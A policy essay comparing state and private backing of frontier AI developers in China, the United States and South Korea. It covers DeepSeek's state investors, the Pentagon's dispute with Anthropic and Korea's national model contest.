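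By May 2026, China required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State-owned enterprises have long held their senior executives' passports, but extending such limits to private firms is unusual. In September, InternetUA reports, officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children needed permission too. That month China also introduced exit bans for people deemed to endanger its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

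Such rules could make recruiting harder. An engineer who wants an international career now has a reason to leave China before becoming important enough to need permission. DeepSeek, which hired mostly young people trained in China, may be affected less than a company trying to attract researchers back from American labs.

Officials also want a say in who owns the companies. In late April 2026, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance, according to Fortune. The United States had already restricted such investment since January 2025, so the instruction probably cost the companies little money.

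The case of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore, alarmed Beijing. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. China made Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. Founders can no longer assume that moving their head office abroad will put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Moonshot, by contrast, was closing its Cayman Islands holding company and transferring investors' stakes to its main Chinese business, according to a Wall Street Journal report from November cited by Sacra. The reported reason is its planned Hong Kong listing, but the change also brings its ownership more firmly under Chinese law.

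In October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency

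The first threshold is about five times the compute used to train the largest Chinese models so far. Only four Chinese models had passed the second by 20 October. They include Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, but none are from DeepSeek. The third is vague enough to cover almost any leading lab, because rankings disagree and a model needs to do well on only one measure. Selling a company that owns a covered technology to a foreign company would also require a licence.

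The effect on open-weight models depends on details the draft left to officials. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports could get automatic licences. A lab with a large model nearly ready would have good reason to publish it before the rules took effect. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says the public could comment until 15 November. But companies had to start registering exports as soon as the ministries published the draft.

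DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have completed this registration, which covers releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported the news on 22 October. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), Stan quotes the account's assurance that companies can carry on selling "as usual". People abroad were already using both companies' models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that this could continue because the proposed rules do not restrict access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The rules apply when a company transfers the model itself or installs it on servers abroad. DeepSeek therefore now has permission to release its models openly, which it used to do without asking.

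### A champion or a supply chain?

Angela Zhang thinks it naive to see the DeepSeek investment as simple support for a national champion. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School describe China's approach as "platform state capitalism", in which the government runs the technology industry much as a company runs an app store. The government attracts firms with subsidies, sets rules for how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. It then buys into some of them to steer what they build.

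In Zhang's account, the state wants its investment to tie DeepSeek to Chinese chips, much as large technology companies tie AI labs to their own computers. Alibaba, for example, has invested in several labs and paid partly in credits for its cloud. Many developers around the world use DeepSeek's models, so if those models run best on Huawei's hardware, more customers will buy that hardware and more programmers will write software for it. The state's return would then come from the whole supply chain, and DeepSeek's own profits would matter less.

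The new controls and the list of October investors both fit the part of the argument about making it hard to leave. Eastmoney lists the chipmaker SMIC, the memory manufacturer ChangXin and the telecoms operators as investors, so companies that make chips, run data centres and sell AI services now all have an interest in DeepSeek.

It is less clear that owning shares helps the state steer companies. DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested, and officials had encouraged it to train on them in 2025, when the state owned no shares in it. A company cut off from the best American chips would have reason to use Huawei's anyway. Eastmoney reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of its October round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising, which suggests it still intended to buy them. If Zhang is right, companies that take the fund's money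 should move to Chinese chips faster than similar companies that do not, but there is no good evidence on that yet.

### The record of the chip funds

American critics of government stakes in AI companies point to the waste and corruption in China's earlier semiconductor funds. Zhang accepts that these problems were widespread but thinks the critics overlook how much China's strategy has changed. The Big Fund has put more than $50 billion into chip companies since 2014, according to The Next Web. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating several people who had managed its money.

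The warning applies only partly to DeepSeek. Corruption is easiest when officials choose projects that nobody else would pay for and whose value nobody else can check. Tencent and CATL invested in DeepSeek alongside the state, and Liang put in twenty times as much as the national fund in June. Because private investors paid for most of both rounds, an official would find it hard to overpay for a friend's company. Anyone can also test DeepSeek's models, whereas it may take years to learn whether a half-built chip factory works.

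Waste could take other forms. DeepSeek wanted about 50 billion yuan in October and got twice that, so it could probably have met its target without the state. In that case the state's money bought shares but no additional research. State-owned China Life and China Mobile might also be slow to admit a mistake. They now stand to lose money if DeepSeek's valuation falls, which gives officials a reason to rescue a company that used to depend on one hedge fund. Kornai's problem would then arise after the startup had succeeded under a fairly hard budget.

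We can't infer much from the fund's terms about which of these outcomes is more likely. Zhang's "platform" may describe the government's aim well, but the chip funds also had a strategy, so having one is not enough to predict the outcome.

### What the models released since June can tell us

State investment would help a developer if it provided something private money could not buy, such as a larger allocation of Huawei's chips or access to government data. It would do harm if researchers left because of the controls, if pressure to use Chinese chips delayed a model, or if work for state customers displaced research. DeepSeek might also stop publishing its models' weights, which would make the models less useful to everyone else, whether or not the company benefited.

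To measure the effect, we would need to compare companies that took the fund's money with similar ones that did not, using models whose training began after the investment. Even that comparison could be biased in either direction. The fund tends to invest just after a strong release, and some of that strength is luck, so the next model may look disappointing for reasons unrelated to the state. But good labs also tend to stay good, so we could credit the fund with progress that would have happened anyway.

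Recent state investment in Moonshot probably does not explain the success of its Kimi K3 model. 华尔街见闻 reports that K3 was the first Chinese open-weight model to rank above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in an independent test. Moonshot presented the model on 16 July, and Exame reported the completed funding round on 29 July. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* says the model's success helped the company raise more than it had planned. The national fund's investment cannot explain the model, which came out before the round closed. The state investors who arrived in May are unlikely to explain it either, since two months is very little time to build a model of that size.

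DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, three months after its first outside funding round. That money may have paid for some of the final training, but DeepSeek had made the main design decisions for the V4 series by April. Success again attracted investors. According to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026), the successful launch pushed investors' demand above what DeepSeek had sought.

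The scores from early November also give little support to a simple link between state investment and model performance. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 9 to 13 points in all six professional fields. Both developers had taken money from the national fund that summer, so the fund's presence as a shareholder does not explain the gap. Alibaba, in which the fund has no reported stake, scored close to DeepSeek.

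There is no sign yet that the investments have made either company more secretive. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in late July, around the time its funding round closed, and DeepSeek's October registration covers open releases. Foreign customers may still become warier. The United States banned DeepSeek from government agencies' systems in October, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. American officials distrusted DeepSeek well before any state fund owned part of it, and having China Mobile as a shareholder will not reduce that distrust.

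DeepSeek's V5 should be more informative, because the company will train it with the new money. But it plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's chips, so a delay could be due to the hardware rather than the shareholders. A better test would be whether DeepSeek can return to Nvidia's chips if the training fails, as it did with R2, now that state-owned companies are shareholders.

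## How much did the United States favour its leading AI firms?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached the frontier before the American government had bought shares in any of them or become a major customer. Large technology companies paid for most of their computing power. Federal money supported much of the earlier research, but the government gave the companies direct favours only after they had reached the frontier, and one of the three soon lost some of those favours.

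### Who paid for the laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and then covered its losses for years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and its parent group forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. This was a soft budget constraint of the kind Kornai described, except that Google covered the losses rather than a state. DeepMind could also use the AI chips that Google designs for itself. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind, so a lab that began as a startup is now part of an incumbent.

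Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit organisation with $1 billion in pledges. It received only about $130 million in donations, too little to train the models its researchers had in mind. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. A year later Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion in total and gained the right to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

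Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its early money came from wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led a $580 million round in 2022. After FTX collapsed that year, Google and Amazon became Anthropic's main backers. Amazon committed $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and Google had invested about $3 billion by early 2025. Both also supplied cloud computing and their own AI chips.

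These companies gave the two startups long-term funding, reserved compute and access to customers, which is much of what governments try to give a national champion. The startups paid some of the money back to the investors as cloud fees, so the announced sums overstate what the support cost the investors. Microsoft's investment fits Salant's model, as Alibaba's stake in Moonshot did.

Because Microsoft, Amazon and Google were competing with each other, each added its own money, whereas a state programme would have divided a fixed budget. A researcher with an unpopular idea could also try another company. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI when they disagreed with its direction and found different backers.

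Private backers made poor choices too. Inflection AI, a startup that Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff less than a year later, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models.

Some of the later money came from foreign governments. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. Both companies already had frontier models by then, so this money cannot explain how they first built them.

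### What the government contributed

The US government has funded AI research for decades. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. The National Science Foundation helped fund the Stanford library project that Google's founders worked on as students. By 2023 the foundation and its partners had committed about $500 million to a network of AI research institutes. As in China, such funding helps explain why the country had so many AI researchers, but not why OpenAI did better than IBM.

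Large direct contracts came much later. In mid-2025 the Pentagon reached agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic could receive at most $400 million between them, about a sixtieth of the roughly $24 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already committed to them. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1, in effect subsidising the government, presumably in the hope of later sales.

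Export controls may have been worth more than the contracts, but nobody has reliably estimated their value. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the controls began, so the controls cannot have helped to build it. They also do not favour any American lab over another. They mainly affect the United States' position relative to China, since slowing a Chinese lab does not make an American model better.

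In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule expanding the controls to stop companies from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. According to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that may supply a lot of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The rule also extends licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

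Federal help with energy and sites has mostly gone to the companies that build power stations and data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. That November the department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the electricity.

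| Federal support | Known amount | Main beneficiaries | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing research | About $1 billion | Universities and companies | 1983–1993 |
| AI research institutes | About $500 million, including partners' money | Universities | By 2023 |
| Chip export controls | Not established | Whole American AI industry | Since October 2022 |
| Pentagon AI agreements | Up to $200 million each | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Mid-2025 |
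| Federal sites and faster permits | Not established | Data-centre developers | Since 2025 |
| Reactor loan | $1 billion | Constellation; Microsoft buys the power | November 2025 |

### Stargate's money

Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, at the White House in January 2025, but the announcement included no federal money. The initial funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, which is backed by a foreign state. The companies said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years.

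Trump offered help supplying electricity for Stargate, and local authorities in Abilene, Texas, its first site, gave the developers tax breaks. This support lowered costs, but private companies still had to raise the capital. The project's $500 billion figure was a target, so it should not count as money spent.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government could guarantee some of the borrowing needed for AI infrastructure. After criticism, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. With a guarantee, taxpayers would have covered losses if OpenAI could not pay for the computing power it had ordered.

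### Talk of government shares

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was considering government stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund through which Americans could receive part of AI companies' profits. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said that some of his and Sanders's views on economics were not far apart.

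A donated stake would give OpenAI no money for research, whereas China's national AI fund paid for its shares in DeepSeek. The US government has also paid for shares in companies in other industries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies, including IBM, about $2 billion for quantum computing in exchange for equity.

A donation of shares to the government could still lead to favour later. If households received dividends from OpenAI's shares, officials would have a reason to protect the company from competitors or rescue it from failure. It is unclear whether any AI lab has transferred shares to the government.

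### The exports programme and its "national champions"

The American AI Exports Program is a clearer case of official status. It began with an executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited applications the following April. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company had to lead each group. Normally at least 51% of the hardware's value had to come from the United States, and Americans had to own at least 51% of the company behind the model.

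A designated group may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and help finding federal finance. The rules guarantee none of these, and the government can still support other companies. Commerce does not rank proposals or limit their number, and it said it would designate every eligible proposal it judged to be in the national interest.

Companies had submitted 78 proposals by the end of the application period, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November Commerce designated 33 groups, about 42% of the applications. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using "SI" for "super intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, because several lead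 more than one group. It notes that selection brings access to government support but does not include an export contract.

The phrase "national champions" comes from a newspaper report published the day before. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, summarises a Wall Street Journal article that said the administration planned to give this title to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The purpose was to sell packages of American technology abroad, so the article was probably describing the exports programme. But the number of companies does not match the 33 groups or their 19 leaders, and IT之家 treats the champions list as a separate plan.

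Commerce's rules define a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign firm that supplies the main hardware or the AI models for a package sold in the firm's home country, so an American lab cannot qualify. The rules and Commerce's July statement confirm the programme and its benefits, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic holds the title of national champion. It is also not established whether Anthropic belongs to any of the 33 groups.

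Designation probably helps chip companies more than AI labs. A chip exporter may wait months for a licence, while a lab can sell access to its models over the internet. The government can also help chip companies more directly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar.

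### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

When the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would be promoted abroad, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was still in force. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses the company's Claude models.

Anthropic and the government had worked together closely until then. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it its agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

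In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use.

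Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and also to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods the government considers essential to national security. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military could not do without it.

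Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though departments such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This may have been the most serious threat, because Anthropic's main sources of compute, Amazon and Google, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

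The formal designation followed in early March. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, signed the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her later that month. In Washington, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

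Meanwhile other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was providing for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it at the White House, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. In its memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military was running it. Lin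 added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic in their civilian business.

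On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic's actions mattered, not its reasons. The majority noted that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might design a model to refuse military tasks. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation.

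The two courts' rulings conflict more than their views of the technology do. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military is already running, but it could train the next one to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would probably notice frequent refusals, but rare ones would be harder to find.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. They do not ban Claude from the rest of the government, and contractors can still do other business with Anthropic.

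The case was still open in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

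Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The next day Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The Wall Street Journal had named Anthropic a future national champion five days earlier. The two positions can legally coexist because Commerce promotes exports while the Pentagon decides what the military buys, but they make it hard to say whether "the state" favours Anthropic.

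### Favour before and after success

The American government funded research that anyone could use, rather than picking OpenAI or Anthropic as future leaders. It became an important customer of both companies only after they had frontier models. The Pentagon, like the state investors in DeepSeek, chose companies that had already succeeded, so its contracts are weak evidence about whether official backing produces good AI.

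Anthropic's case offers some evidence about what happens when a leading lab loses that favour. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Investors evidently thought the company could do without the military's business, but Lin had kept the broadest measures blocked since March. Anthropic told the court that if those measures returned, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. No one rebutted this evidence, but it came from the company itself.

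If the estimate is roughly right, the government could do Anthropic far more harm through other companies than by cancelling its own contract. Relying on Amazon and Google had allowed Anthropic to grow without state support, but it also made the company vulnerable to state pressure, because a lab's suppliers and customers may not want to lose the government's business.

The American record is good evidence that a country can reach the frontier without its government choosing a lab in advance. But the United States had Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could each risk billions of dollars on research that might fail. Few countries have even one such company, so other governments cannot assume that private investors would fund a frontier lab without state support.

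## What happens when a country behind the frontier picks its model developers?

Incumbents and startups can be compared more fairly in South Korea than in China or the United States, because both competed there for the same public chips under the same rules. Every contestant was a state-favoured firm while it built its models for the contest, so being state-favoured cannot explain why one beat another. France, India, the Gulf states and Russia made different choices, and on the available evidence their models have fallen further behind.

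### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams. Four were led by LG AI Research, part of the LG conglomerate; SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator; Naver Cloud, part of the leading Korean search company; and NC AI, part of a games company. Upstage, founded in 2020, was the only startup leading a team. Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, and Motif Technologies, a young offshoot of the AI-software company Moreh, did not make the list.

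The ministry planned to test the teams every six months and drop one each time until two remained. The main support was compute. Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the remaining teams were to get about 1,000 each in the second half. An official quoted in Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026) put the cost of renting 1,000 chips for six months at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

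The teams were consortia. Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* lists eight members of SK Telecom's consortium, including a games company, a chip startup and two universities. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), a startup official said that forming and running a consortium was itself a heavy burden for a small company.

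### What counts as a homegrown model?

The rules required teams to train their models from scratch, but critics accused three of the five of relying on Chinese work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud used open-source technology from Alibaba. Critics also said that Upstage's model resembled one from Zhipu and that SK Telecom's configuration was similar to DeepSeek's.

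These accusations concerned different kinds of reuse. A model consists of a design, which sets out how its parts process text, and parameters, the numbers produced by training. Developers publish their designs and others copy them freely, as most Chinese labs once did with Meta's Llama. Copying parameters matters more in a contest about independence, because they result from somebody else's data and computing time. A developer that starts from them has not shown that it could build a model if the supplier stopped publishing.

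Upstage opened its training records to show that it had started from random parameters, and its accuser apologised. SK Telecom's model was alleged to resemble DeepSeek's in design. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver passed the technical assessment but had used part of an Alibaba model directly. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* describes Naver's method as fine-tuning foreign models, meaning training them further, which would be more extensive reuse than borrowing one component. On either account, the government dropped a capable developer because it valued independence as well as performance.

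The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. NC AI had scored poorly on performance and applicability. LG won the round, with 33.6 of 40 points on benchmarks, 31.6 of 35 from experts and all 25 from users.

Because the ministry had planned to drop only one team, it offered the empty place to any qualified company, including the two it had just eliminated. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw little to gain relative to the risk. A second loss would hurt a well-known company's reputation more than an unknown startup's. Motif took the place in February.

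### How the startups did against the conglomerates

For the second round, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four teams' new models. The table combines the scores in Segye Ilbo's *AI 싸움은 체급 순이 아니었다… 독파모 성적표 뒤집힌 이유 [핫 IT(잇)슈]* with the sizes in 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process any one word.

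| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Artificial Analysis score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif (startup) | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage (startup) | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom (incumbent) | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research (incumbent) | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | Advanced |

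Upstage beat SK Telecom by 2 points and LG by 6, with a model about a third the size of either. Segye Ilbo suggests that LG spent much of a short development period making its model larger and keeping it stable, leaving less time for post-training. LG described the work as preparation for a flagship model that could compete worldwide. If so, its low score may be a poor guide to what it could build with another year.

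Five days after these scores came out, the ministry eliminated Motif, which had the highest score. The index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. The ministry seems to have converted the scores roughly in proportion, so Motif's 47 became 11.9 points and its 16-point lead over LG was worth only about 4. The other 75 points came from a Korean benchmark (15), ten outside experts (35), the heads of 49 AI startups (15) and 185 members of the public (10).

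*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the conglomerates won all of those other categories. SK Telecom scored highest on the Korean benchmark (13.4 points) and with the startup heads (11.6). LG scored highest with the experts (29.5) and the public (7.6). Upstage won no category but finished ahead of Motif overall.

The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done less well on usability and applicability (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). SK Telecom had already put its model into large commercial services, and Upstage was working with the web portal Daum and the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI. Motif was also the only one of the four that required companies to get written permission before using its model commercially.

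The ministry had good reasons not to rely on one index. A team that knows which tests will count can train for them, and the mostly English index misses Korean-language ability. But points for existing services and partners favour companies that already have customers, and having customers is weak evidence of who can build the best model.

After its elimination, Motif said it could not have built its model if the government had not given a small new startup a chance. Its result and Upstage's show that startups can match conglomerates when both have public chips, but four teams are too few to conclude that startups are better in general, and LG had led the benchmarks seven months earlier.

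None of the four came close to the frontier. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, notes that Motif 3 scored 2 points more than MiniMax's M3 but 5 less than Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's best open-weight model, scored 57 in July on what seems to be nearly the same version of the index. Motif scored about 82% of that, Upstage 65% and LG 54%. These ratios are a crude measure, but reaching 95% of even a Chinese rival's score would have required a 54.

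### The 2027 frontier project

Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 helped persuade Korean officials that the contest was too small. On 2 October Ryu announced a separate frontier project, to begin in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of government equity. Of that, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data, according to the Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Participating companies would have to match the state's money.

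The first sum, 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 chips, works out at 390 million won, or nearly $300,000, per chip. This is far more than a chip alone should cost, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings and running costs. The same sum would rent 10,000 B200s for nearly five years at the rate the ministry quoted.

In an interview (안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*), Ryu said it was unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies. The government hopes instead to come close to China's best open-weight models. This target is more modest than the contest's original 95% target, though it has far more money behind it.

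The ministry had first considered giving the project to the contest's two finalists. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that handing more than 10,000 chips to existing winners could look like favouritism. The ministry therefore opened a new competition and switched from grants to equity, which lets the public share in any profits. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment.

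Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a single company with so much capital could become a privileged monopoly. Park also feared that the government would press businesses to contribute. If it did, the private money would no longer be evidence that investors believed in the project.

The final amount of state money is unclear. Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September that the investment would come through a new Future Fund. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) confirms that parliament created the fund on 2 December to invest extra tax revenue from the semiconductor industry. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) gives the ministry's breakdown of its own 29.7 trillion won budget,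 which includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people but does not list the frontier project separately.

The government also funds AI companies through its Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money. The fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by November, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026).

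### Should South Korea pool its resources?

Ryu said that companies and experts had agreed that giving each contestant a few more chips would not close the gap, and that competing at the frontier required concentrating chips, data and people. The companies had an interest in saying so, since they could hope to join a project with ten times as many chips. But the argument is plausible at Korea's scale, because having only 1,000 chips limits how large a model a team can train and how many experiments it can run beforehand.

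In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob predicts that companies and public bodies would choose a frontier model over the contest's models if Korea had both. Money spent on the second-best model would then be partly wasted. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University disagrees, because small and specialised models have their own uses. Choi also thinks improving the contest's models may be faster than starting again, and warns against buying the same data twice.

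The contest also had drawbacks. Ryu acknowledged that it stigmatised the losers, and Korea lost the participation of Naver, one of its most experienced developers. Bae said the government eliminated teams because it had too few chips when it planned the project. Now that more chips are available, Bae wants to support more companies, including startups. This would move the national project away from elimination just as the frontier project concentrates its resources.

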